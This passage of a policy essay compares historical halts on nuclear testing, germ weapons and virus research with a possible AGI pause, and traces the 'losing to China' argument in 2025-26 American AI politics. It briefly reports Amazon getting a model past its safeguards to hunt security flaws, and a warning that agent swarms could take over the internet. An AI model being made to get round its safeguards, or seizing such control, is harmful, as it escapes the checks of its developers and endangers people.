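| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush | 95–0 | Very little |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | 71–26 | $85 billion for nuclear weapons over ten years |

Nixon had to bargain over SALT I. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff made a late demand for new weapons, he agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. But Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway. Nixon also told his staff to lobby hawkish senators one by one and assure them that the military fully supported him. He expected trouble from the right of his party, but Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, pointed out that in practice those Republicans had "nowhere else to go".

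Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, was the most important critic of SALT I, but he settled for Nixon's promise to fix its unequal limits in the next treaty. It's hard to imagine him accepting such a promise from Carter, whose treaty he compared to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

Carter started in a much worse position. Just after the 1978 elections, a White House aide calculated that Carter needed to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. Carter had tried to please Jackson by letting one of Jackson's protégés, General Edward Rowny, represent the Joint Chiefs at the talks, but Rowny resigned just before the signing. The White House then hoped for support from Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, but Baker, who wanted to run for president, came out against the treaty in June 1979.

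That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat. Senator Lawton Chiles told a reporter that SALT was so complicated "it hurts your head", so senators looked for a colleague they could trust, and they trusted Nunn on military questions. Nunn said he would support the treaty in return for a bigger defence budget. In August he and two colleagues asked for real increases of at least 4% to 5%, rather than the 3% Carter had proposed.

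Carter disliked the demand. It was more than even the Pentagon had asked for, inflation was high, and three senators who favoured arms control had warned him not to build up weapons that the treaty didn't limit. He conceded part of it in October, and on December 12 he announced an increase of about 4%. Nunn was still not satisfied. Five days later he and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about America's slipping military position, although Nunn was reportedly leaning towards voting for the treaty. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of the month, and Carter gave up on a vote on the treaty.

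Kreps and colleagues take this as evidence that a dove can nearly secure a treaty through concessions even in bad conditions. They may be too optimistic, since nobody knows how many of the undecided senators Nunn would have brought with him. Nunn also doesn't fit their model well. The endorser who can demand concessions is supposed to be more hawkish than the pivotal senator, but Nunn was slightly to that senator's left on a standard left-right measure of senators' votes. Jackson and Baker fit the description better, and Carter had failed to win them over.

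The two later treaties, SORT and New START, are a closer match. SORT required each country to cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and had so little verification of its own that Senator John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty" as the Senate had ever considered. The Senate still approved it unanimously. New START set a limit of 1,550 and included a new inspection system, but Republicans fought it for most of 2010.

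Some of the resistance was about Obama himself, who had said he wanted a world without nuclear weapons. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that people with that goal could not bargain effectively. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in the White House, thought that Bush could have told senators to trust him, but that they did not trust Obama to have negotiated the best deal.

Obama sought the endorsement of Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, whose colleagues had more or less authorised him to bargain for them. The two sides were in touch at least 30 times. In May 2010 Obama promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal, and he added $4.1 billion after Republicans did well in the November elections. Kyl still withdrew his support that month. Obama left the offer in place and won endorsements from another Republican, Bob Corker, and from secretaries of state who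 had served the previous five Republican presidents. The treaty passed in December, but only about a third of the Republicans who voted supported it.

The model assumes that a side payment and a treaty pass together or not at all, so it excludes an endorser who negotiates a larger payment and then withholds support. Obama could recover from Kyl's refusal because the money also appealed to other Republicans. If he had offered something that only Kyl wanted, he would have had nothing left to bargain with.

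These comparisons can't show that a president's reputation made the difference. By 2010 Russia had invaded Georgia, the parties were further apart, and New START contained more for senators to argue about. The Republican presidents' easy wins also have a simpler explanation. Most Democrats want arms control and will vote for a Republican's treaty, and a Republican president can usually bring along his own party. A Democratic president has to offer concessions to win Republican votes. Credibility might matter much less than this difference in party support.

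The Senate has still approved most of the treaties submitted by Democratic presidents, and Kreps and colleagues find no significant difference between the parties' success rates. The outright defeat on their list is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which Bill Clinton signed in 1996. The Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with only 7% of Republicans voting for it. It was also the treaty most like a permanent pause, since it would have banned every nuclear test.

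Most voters paid little attention to these fights. Shortly before the vote on New START, the Pew Research Center found that 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. An AI pause would probably be more visible, because it would affect companies and products that people know.

### Reagan and the INF Treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some conservatives who had supported Reagan for years were appalled. Howard Phillips, the head of the Conservative Caucus, called Reagan a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda. Newspaper advertisements compared him to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who had signed the Munich agreement with Hitler. In the Senate, Jesse Helms of North Carolina led the opposition.

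The campaign failed, and the Senate approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, with 91% of voting Republicans in favour. George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice president, had supported the treaty from the start, unlike most of his rivals for the Republican nomination, and he won both the nomination and the presidency that year. So a hawk's own side can accuse him of letting the country fall behind, but Reagan's critics, like Nixon's in 1972, could hardly turn to the Democrats, who favoured the treaty even more.

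Reagan had advantages besides his reputation. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846, and Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet soil that earlier leaders had refused. Carter might have got that treaty through the Senate too. Americans had also warmed to Gorbachev. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) cites a poll from around the time of the signing in which twice as many people viewed him favourably as unfavourably.

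### When only one side holds elections

Gorbachev was a dove and acted like one, which counts against the idea that peace requires a hawk. Goldfien argues that the idea holds only for leaders who face voters. Making peace with a rival takes a leader who wants a deal and can get it accepted at home. Hawks are good at getting deals accepted but seldom want them, and doves have the opposite problem. If a leader doesn't need the public's approval, the hawk's advantage disappears and the dove's desire for a deal matters more. Goldfien therefore expects the best peacemakers to be hawks in democracies and doves in autocracies.

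Some unelected leaders answer to generals or party officials. Goldfien thinks a hawk has no special advantage with these people, because they usually know as much about foreign affairs as the leader does and don't need to guess whether a deal is safe.

His evidence is the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s. Gorbachev replaced his hard-line foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and showed little concern about public opinion. He also saw why Reagan's reputation was useful. In 1986 Nixon visited him and urged him to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a softer president, and Gorbachev readily agreed. After Reagan's death, Gorbachev wrote that the most important thing had been that Reagan "had the trust of the American people".

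The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, was an elected hardliner, and many Israelis reasoned that if even he was willing to give up the Sinai Peninsula, there must be no better choice. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, faced no real election. Several of his top aides resigned over the talks and security forces broke up student protests, but he continued the talks.

Goldfien chose two cases in which the leaders made peace, so they can't show how often such pairs fail. He also underrates the risk of restraint for unelected leaders, who can still be overthrown or killed. Soldiers belonging to an Islamist group assassinated Sadat in 1981, partly because he had made peace with Israel. Communist hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991, though mainly over the break-up of the Soviet Union.

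If Goldfien is right, a pause between the United States and China would be most likely under a hawkish American president and a Chinese leader who wanted restraint. A Chinese leader has reason to be wary of an American dove, because the Senate might reject the dove's agreement or the next president might cancel it. A Chinese leader who wanted a lasting pause might therefore wait for a hawk, even if the dove offered more.

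China's lack of elections would also create a problem in Washington. The Chinese government could begin a pause without asking voters, but it could also end one that way, as the Soviet Union did when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. Knowing this, American senators would probably want stronger verification or larger side payments before they approved a pause.

A dove may have one advantage abroad that partly makes up for these problems. Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that rival governments have a reason to concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because a dove who comes home with nothing may lose office to someone worse for them. A dovish president could then show the Senate a better deal and offer less in return for its approval. But the president might not keep the whole benefit because, as Kreps and colleagues point out, an endorser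 can always ask for more once the negotiators have finished.

### Hawks who do not want to stop

Hawks seldom want restraint, which is the obvious objection to relying on them. In the earlier example, voters believed the hawk because the hawk rarely ordered a pause. Even when a pause was safe, the hawk ordered one only 40% of the time and missed the other opportunities. The dove took every safe opportunity but could not convince people. If hawks paused more readily, voters would have less reason to treat a hawk's pause as a sign that it was safe.

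In Kreps and colleagues' model, the most hawkish presidents sign nothing, because even the smallest cuts the rival would accept are too large for them. Moderate hawks are the useful ones, and they may be hard to recognise in advance. Reagan hated nuclear weapons and had hoped to abolish them, which few would have guessed from his 1980 campaign. Even so, he signed no arms treaty with the Soviet Union in his first term.

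The historical record also makes hawks look better at restraint than they are. Hawks tend to negotiate when conditions are already good, as Bush did with a friendly Russia in 2002, so their agreements pass easily. The record doesn't include the agreements that hawks could have reached but never sought.

Waiting for a willing hawk might be reasonable if the danger is far away. If the president facing the failed safety test is a dove, there may be no time to wait, and concessions to hawks may be the only way to get a pause of more than a few months approved. But those concessions can undo some of what the pause achieves. Kreps and colleagues show that a strongly dovish president can end up with more total military effort than a moderate one, because the concessions outweigh the deeper cuts in the treaty. Kennedy's test ban came with a promise of more underground tests. If a president won support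 for a six-month halt at the commercial labs by expanding the Pentagon's own AI research, some of the dangerous work might move there.

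## Why did some national halts outlast the leaders who ordered them?

Even when a president wins approval for a pause, the next president can often cancel it. Some halts have survived many changes of president. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and has tested no nuclear weapons since 1992. Other halts were interrupted. France stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, resumed in 1995 and stopped for good in 1996. The American government paused funding for some dangerous virus experiments in 2014, lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced broader limits in 2025.

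### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use germs to kill or disable people. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He did not make the halt depend on what the Soviet Union did. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile but kept researching defences.

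When Nixon halted the US germ weapons programme, it had just "reached fruition after 25 years of effort", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of retaliating in kind. But Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, favoured giving the weapons up, and Nixon thought he could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Germ weapons were also unpredictable, and poorer countries might copy them if the United States showed that they worked.

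Nixon found other work for the people and buildings. Part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the army's main germ warfare laboratory, became a cancer research centre, and army scientists stayed on to develop vaccines and other defences.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials publicly voiced suspicions the next year, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The scale of the programme became clear only after senior scientists began to defect in 1989.

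Reagan accused the Soviet Union of cheating and spent more on defence against biological weapons, but he never restarted the programme to make them. He did restart production of chemical weapons in 1987, after years of asking Congress for the money. The United States had stopped making them in 1969 but kept its stockpile. Military planners could see a use for nerve gas in a European war, but they had more trouble finding one for germs, which can take days to make anyone ill.

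Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons had no treaty behind it at first. The Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention only in December 1974, four months after he resigned. By then, a president who wanted the weapons back would have had to rebuild the programme.

### A test moratorium that outlived its own law

Congress imposed the halt to US nuclear testing over President George H. W. Bush's objections. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in 1990 and declared a moratorium in 1991, shortly before it collapsed. In 1992 senators attached a nine-month halt to a spending bill. Bush signed the bill a month before the presidential election, perhaps because it also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. The law allowed up to 15 more tests after the nine months, mostly to check safety, and banned all tests after September 1996 unless another country tested.

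Bill Clinton never used the 15 tests. He extended the moratorium in July 1993 and kept it in place when China tested that October. The weapons laboratories, which had wanted to keep testing, got a programme called stockpile stewardship in return. It checks that ageing weapons still work, using supercomputers, lasers and underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the government has relied on this programme since 1993. It costs billions of dollars a year, and much of that money goes to the laboratories best placed to argue for new tests.

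Clinton then tried to make the halt permanent through the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999. Senator Jon Kyl had quietly lined up enough opponents to defeat it before its supporters began to campaign. Opponents argued that nobody could reliably detect very small tests, and that stockpile stewardship was too new for the country to give up testing permanently.

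The US moratorium on nuclear testing survived the Senate's 1999 vote against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. George W. Bush opposed the treaty when he ran for president but supported the moratorium, and he kept it for his eight years in office. Many of the senators who voted against the treaty also had little wish to test soon. They objected to promising that the country would never test again, and the moratorium required no such promise because any president could end it.

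The legal ban on American nuclear testing apparently lapsed in May 1998, when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, because the 1992 law lifts the ban once a foreign state tests. The Arms Control Association (2025) argues that the United States must still refrain from testing because it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, even though the Senate never approved it. But the 1992 law, which began the halt, has placed little restraint on presidents since 1998, and none of them has ordered a test.

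Trump came closest to ending the moratorium. In October 2025, minutes before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, he announced on social media that the United States would test its nuclear weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that he would not say whether he meant nuclear explosions, which only North Korea has carried out this century, or routine tests of the missiles that carry the warheads. Trump argued that other countries were testing. Russia, China and Pakistan denied it, and experts dispute American claims about small secret tests in Russia and China, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

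Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the government was planning only "non-critical explosions", which involve no chain reaction (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*). Brandon Williams, the Trump appointee who runs the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the warheads, had told senators in April 2025 that he would not advise testing. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, Trump's nominee to command the nuclear forces, also saw no need for it, and officials were still working out how to carry out Trump's directive (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). Wright repeated in May that the country did not need explosive tests, though he and Williams acknowledged that the president could still choose to hold them (ExchangeMonitor, *Wright*, 2026).

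The administration has since tried to catch other countries testing. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. The experiment imitated a nuclear explosion muffled to avoid detection, a method Edward Teller warned about when Eisenhower was president. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to allegations that China is secretly testing this way. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites.

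After more than thirty years without explosive nuclear tests, restarting them would also be slow and would upset people at home. AIP reports that preparations for a test could take years. Jacky Rosen, a Democratic senator from Nevada, where the tests would take place, has warned of severe damage to the state's economy and environment, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*.

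### France stops, restarts and stops again

François Mitterrand, France's Socialist president, suspended nuclear tests in April 1992 and invited the other nuclear powers to follow. He did not need a law to do this. From 1993 he shared power with a conservative government. Many of its members wanted to resume testing, but he refused. In 1994 he predicted that his successors would not resume it either.

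In June 1995, within a month of taking office, Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume nuclear testing, which François Mitterrand had predicted his successors would not do. Chirac planned a final series of eight tests, after which France would sign the test ban treaty. He said the tests would confirm that French weapons were reliable and provide the data needed for computer simulations to replace future explosions. France had carried out about 200 tests by then, against more than 1,000 by the United States, so its scientists had less data for building simulations.

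The tests, on two atolls in French Polynesia, caused an uproar. Rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport terminal, shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine, and Australia and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors. In polls, around 60% of French people opposed the tests. Chirac's popularity fell steeply that autumn, but his plans to cut welfare spending, which led to weeks of strikes, probably did more of the damage.

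Chirac held six of the eight planned tests and announced a permanent end to testing in January 1996. France approved the test ban treaty in 1998 and dismantled its test site. The protests may explain why he stopped two tests early, but he had promised from the beginning to stop. The weapons scientists now had the data they had lacked during Mitterrand's moratorium, so they had much less reason to lobby for another round.

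Voters could see these explosions on television and had got used to there being very few of them. Ending a long halt is therefore a visible change that a leader may have to defend, as leaders normally have to defend starting one.

### The pause on virus experiments

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Supporters say the work helps scientists recognise dangerous strains before they emerge in nature. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

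In October 2014, a few months after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious through the air in mammals. The pause covered only new federal money, and officials asked other scientists to stop such work voluntarily (U.S. government, 2014). They expected to agree on a new policy and lift the pause in less than a year.

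The US pause on funding high-risk virus research outlasted Obama's presidency mainly because the review took more than three years. When the pause ended in December 2017, Trump had been president for eleven months. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that the pause had stopped 21 projects, 10 of which later got exemptions. A panel of senior health officials was then to review the riskiest proposals, which Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, did not consider a particularly significant change. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, thought that the review should reject such experiments altogether and that the limits should also cover private money.

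Scientists still disagree about whether the Covid-19 virus came from animals or a laboratory, but suspicion of a laboratory origin turned an obscure dispute about research grants into a political cause. In his May 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous experiments with too little oversight. He suspended federal funding for such experiments in the United States and ended it in China.

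Biden's officials had written stricter rules, which were due to take effect the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes how universities had prepared for those rules before the White House ordered their replacement. Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for this research. The suspension halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis was an odd target for a rule meant to prevent pandemics, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

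In July 2026 the administration adopted a ban on federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen more contagious or recreating an extinct one, to replace the suspension. The suspension stays in force until agencies write their detailed rules. Microbiologists objected that the ban would make the country worse at responding to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The NIH director presented the ban as a promise kept, in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

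A politician can claim credit for preventing a disaster when voters believe they have already lived through a similar one. Trump's order also presented restraint as toughness on China by cutting off American money for Chinese laboratories. Opponents could hardly accuse him of letting China win a race he described as reckless.

### Which explanations hold up?

| | US biological weapons | US nuclear tests | French nuclear tests | US gain-of-function funding |
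|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the halt | Nixon, 1969 | Congress, 1992, extended by Clinton | Mitterrand, 1992 | Obama administration, 2014 |
| What rivals were doing | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | Russia had stopped, China tested until 1996 | Russia had already stopped, the US stopped later in 1992, China tested until 1996 | No open race, and foreign laboratories could continue |
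| Who objected | Joint Chiefs | George H. W. Bush and the weapons laboratories | Conservatives and weapons scientists | Many virologists |
| Law or treaty | Treaty approved in 1974 | 1992 law, whose ban apparently lapsed in 1998 | None until the treaty of 1996 | None |
| What was offered instead | Defensive and cancer research | Stockpile stewardship | Computer simulation, not ready until 1996 | Exemptions, then a review panel |
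| How it ended | Still in force | Still in force | Broken in 1995, permanent from 1996 | Lifted in 2017, broader limits from 2025 |

Four cases are too few to test five explanations conclusively. The American and French test halts hardly count as separate cases, because they encouraged each other and both began as the Cold War ended. Still, some of the explanations fit the cases much better than others.

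Having a substitute for the halted work seems to matter a good deal. American weapons scientists got stockpile stewardship, and Chirac stopped testing for good once French scientists had the data for their own substitute. By the 1990s, testing served mostly to keep existing weapons reliable, and in both countries the substitute met that need and kept the laboratories open. The 2017 review panel gave virologists a way to get the same experiments approved rather than a substitute for them, which is probably why Collins thought so little had changed.

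The low perceived value of germ weapons is a good explanation for why that halt lasted, and the contrast with nerve gas supports it. But the reasoning can become circular, because it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever a leader gave up can't have been worth much. The Joint Chiefs did not think germ weapons were worthless in 1969. It is fairer to say that the president had a substitute for them, which makes it hard to separate the effect of low value from the effect of having a substitute.

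America's existing lead helps explain why its hawks could accept a halt to nuclear testing. Experts warned in 2025 that if the United States resumed testing, its rivals would too, and could catch up (Losey, *Experts*, 2025). China has carried out only 45 tests, so it has more to learn from new ones. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three reasons for limiting weapons: to disarm, to make war less tempting, and to preserve an advantage over a dangerous rival. It argues that successful agreements have served several of these purposes at once. The test moratorium did too, since people who wanted fewer nuclear weapons and those who wanted America to stay ahead could both support it.

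But a lead alone is not enough to make a halt last. The United States had also carried out more tests than the Soviet Union by 1963, yet it went on testing underground for another 29 years. The 1992 halt lasted because the Soviet Union had collapsed. The main rival had stopped testing, and the American military needed fewer new warheads.

Legal form only partly explains why some halts lasted. Nixon's halt held for five years without a treaty, and the American test moratorium continued after its law apparently lapsed and its treaty was defeated, although Bush would not have stopped testing without that law. Law matters more when the government does not own the project. Nixon could close a laboratory and Mitterrand could call off a test, but a ban on federal grants does not apply to a privately funded scientist. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life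 Sciences Research* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new statute.

Rivals' conduct had surprisingly little effect on whether halts lasted. Clinton kept the moratorium while China tested, and the United States did not revive its germ weapons programme even though the Soviet Union was running the largest in history. Secrecy probably helped, because a president can't lose votes over a Soviet programme that voters know almost nothing about. By the time defectors had described it, the Soviet Union was falling apart. A halt is at risk at home when people can see that a rival is ahead, and neither China's tests nor the Soviet germ programme gave them a lead they could see.

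The cases suggest a sixth explanation, that restarting became harder each year. Nixon destroyed the stockpile, France dismantled its test site, and American officials would need a long time to prepare an explosive test. By contrast, the funding pause left the laboratories intact, and scientists were ready to resubmit their proposals when it ended.

### What this means for AGI

AGI's high perceived value would make a halt harder to sustain. Its developers expect it to be useful for almost everything, including war, and nothing in the American arsenal would do the same job. Nixon could give up biological weapons in 1969 because the United States had nuclear weapons, but no president can be as sure of matching a rival's AGI with something else.

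As a partial substitute for training more capable models, the government could let frontier labs keep selling and improving applications of their existing models and use their chips to run them. That would give the labs an income and might satisfy most of their customers, but it would not satisfy a general or a company founder who wants AGI itself. Stockpile stewardship worked because by the 1990s presidents mainly wanted to keep the weapons they already had, whereas the point of an AI race is to build something new.

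A lead in AI would also be harder to preserve during a halt than a lead in nuclear weapons. America's store of nuclear test data keeps its value because China can't match it without setting off explosions that others might detect. If American labs stopped training and Chinese labs did not, the gap would shrink. A halt would therefore protect the leader in AI only if the rival stopped too.

Voters could probably see the rival's progress more easily than they could see the Soviet germ programme. Companies release their models and advertise what they can do, so Americans would see a Chinese lead on their phones and in their offices. A secret military project would attract less attention, but it would worry officials more if they found out about it.

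An AI lab that kept its chips, its staff and a saved copy of its model could resume training within days. That might make a president more willing to order a pause, since Kennedy escaped blame in 1961 partly by resuming nuclear tests quickly. It would also let the next president end the pause before anyone could organise to defend it, which was never possible with the nuclear test site in Nevada.

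The funding pause on virus research is the closest legal match to an AGI pause, because much of the work in both fields lies outside the government's direct control. Frontier labs depend even less on federal grants than virologists do, so a president could not stop them by withholding money. The virus case also shows how an AGI pause might get a second chance. Limits on virus research returned in a broader form after a disaster that many people blamed on the research, even without conclusive evidence.

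Even then, the limits might not extend to AI. The 2026 policy generally exempts purely computational research, including work that uses software to design new pathogens, but it applies once a scientist plans to make one in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) pointed out that the administration set up a group of officials to monitor biology research that uses AI, rather than cutting off its funding.

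## How is the charge of losing to China used in American AI politics?

Trump presented his limits on virus research as toughness towards China, but he argues that limits on American AI companies would help China win. Kennedy in 1960 and Reagan in 1980 made similar charges that the country was falling behind. Politicians now use the charge against measures much milder than a pause, and in the summer of 2026 critics used it against Trump himself.

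### The Action Plan and the fight over state laws

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The introduction, signed by David Sacks, predicted that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, Lissner (2026) describes the plan as a blueprint for dominance through faster innovation, less regulation and a "build, baby, build" approach to data centres.

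Republicans in Congress were already using the argument. That spring they had added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate. At a hearing in May he argued that the United States would beat China by innovating faster, and that European-style regulation would get in the way.

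On July 1, 2025, three weeks before the Action Plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The opposition was smaller than the tally suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted for removal once they knew they had lost. But the China argument had not persuaded the many Republican governors who objected to losing their powers, or Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to keep state laws that protected children and musicians.

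Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, later tried to put similar language into the annual defence bill. Congress refused again, according to a column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series, so Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. A president can't repeal state laws, but the order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, as *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* describes. It also threatened to withhold federal money from states with "the most onerous and excessive laws".

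One of the laws at issue was California's SB 53, which mostly requires large AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, promised at its launch in 2025 to oppose policies that would let China take the lead in AI. It later ran attack ads against a sponsor of a New York bill similar to SB 53.

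The same argument came up in May 2026, when Trump called off the signing of his order on voluntary testing. He told reporters he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a lab taking part in a 90-day review would release its models later than a lab that refused, a real disadvantage in a fast race. They also quote a source who said Trump "just hates regulation". If that is right, he might have dropped the order even if China had no AI industry.

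### The case against stopping

The argument is strongest against a unilateral pause. It assumes that advanced AI will make armies and economies much more powerful, and that the Chinese government would carry on if the United States stopped. On those assumptions, a pause would transfer that power to a one-party state without removing the danger, because Chinese companies would build the same systems a little later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) warned that America's economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage.

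The leading labs have made this argument too. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz's hearing in 2025 that requiring government approval before companies release AI models would be disastrous for America's lead. In an essay about how the competition might look in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in developing AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. It mainly wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, which is compatible with strict safety rules at home.

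The charge is often vague about what China would gain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how a general worry about the misuse of AI narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to a worry about China reaching AGI first and gaining "unspecified advantages". A lead of a few months matters little for most products, but it could matter a great deal under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, because the leader might then gain a permanent lead. Recursive self-improvement is also what the people calling for a slowdown fear most, so anyone who cites it to show that the race is vital has to accept that the race may be dangerous.

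### The exchange of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the leading labs to slow down together. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

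Amodei had anticipated the China argument and proposed tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft, so that American labs could slow down without losing their lead. He also wanted verifiable agreements with China. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Altman did so the same day and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators.

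Trump replied on September 13 that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, though he allowed that "we can put guardrails" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a conference and told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax". On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

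Trump was making two separate claims, that the dangers are imaginary and that a pause would put the lead over China at risk. If the dangers are imaginary, a pause is pointless whatever China does. The second claim is an argument for people who think the dangers may be real, and it does not rebut Amodei's proposals for protecting the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued more cautiously, warning that rushed regulation could give China an advantage, but he also wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the labs to meet and agree on safeguards.

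Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading labs wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. He also suggested that the labs feared lawsuits if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

Sacks also told the labs to slow themselves down, which is hard to reconcile with the China argument. If a slowdown at Anthropic and OpenAI would let China win, it would do so whether it was voluntary or ordered by the government. Sacks could reply that when only some labs slow down, other American labs keep racing and the country keeps its lead. That reply was weaker in September 2026 because the heads of most of the leading labs had backed the slowdown.

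By early December Amodei had followed up with a plan for legislation, including a requirement that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

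He had made the same complaint in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic warned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It was more convincing then because, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out, labs with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. A compulsory wait would first delay the labs with the best models, and those labs are asking for it. They could still benefit if the rules came with audits and paperwork that a small company couldn't afford.

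### The summer when Trump was accused of helping China

The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 held back American AI three months before Trump, who was responsible for it, refused to slow AI down. It is the closest recent case of an American leader suffering politically for restraint.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and made Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. Amazon then reportedly found a way to make Fable search for security flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from finding, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The Commerce Department issued its order on June 12. Even the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos, lost access.

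Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the flaw. The White House said it was balancing innovation with national security and that the United States was still "by far the world leader".

Critics brought up China within days. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, called banning Fable while selling China the chips to build its own version "a gift to China", according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. Neil Shah, a technology analyst, told Fortune (2026) that the ban was "a great move for China". Security experts worried that the ban might have given China an opening to develop AI for cyberattacks, according to a Politico report quoted by Goddard (2026) in *Trump's AI Flip-Flopping Could Be a Gift to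 China*.

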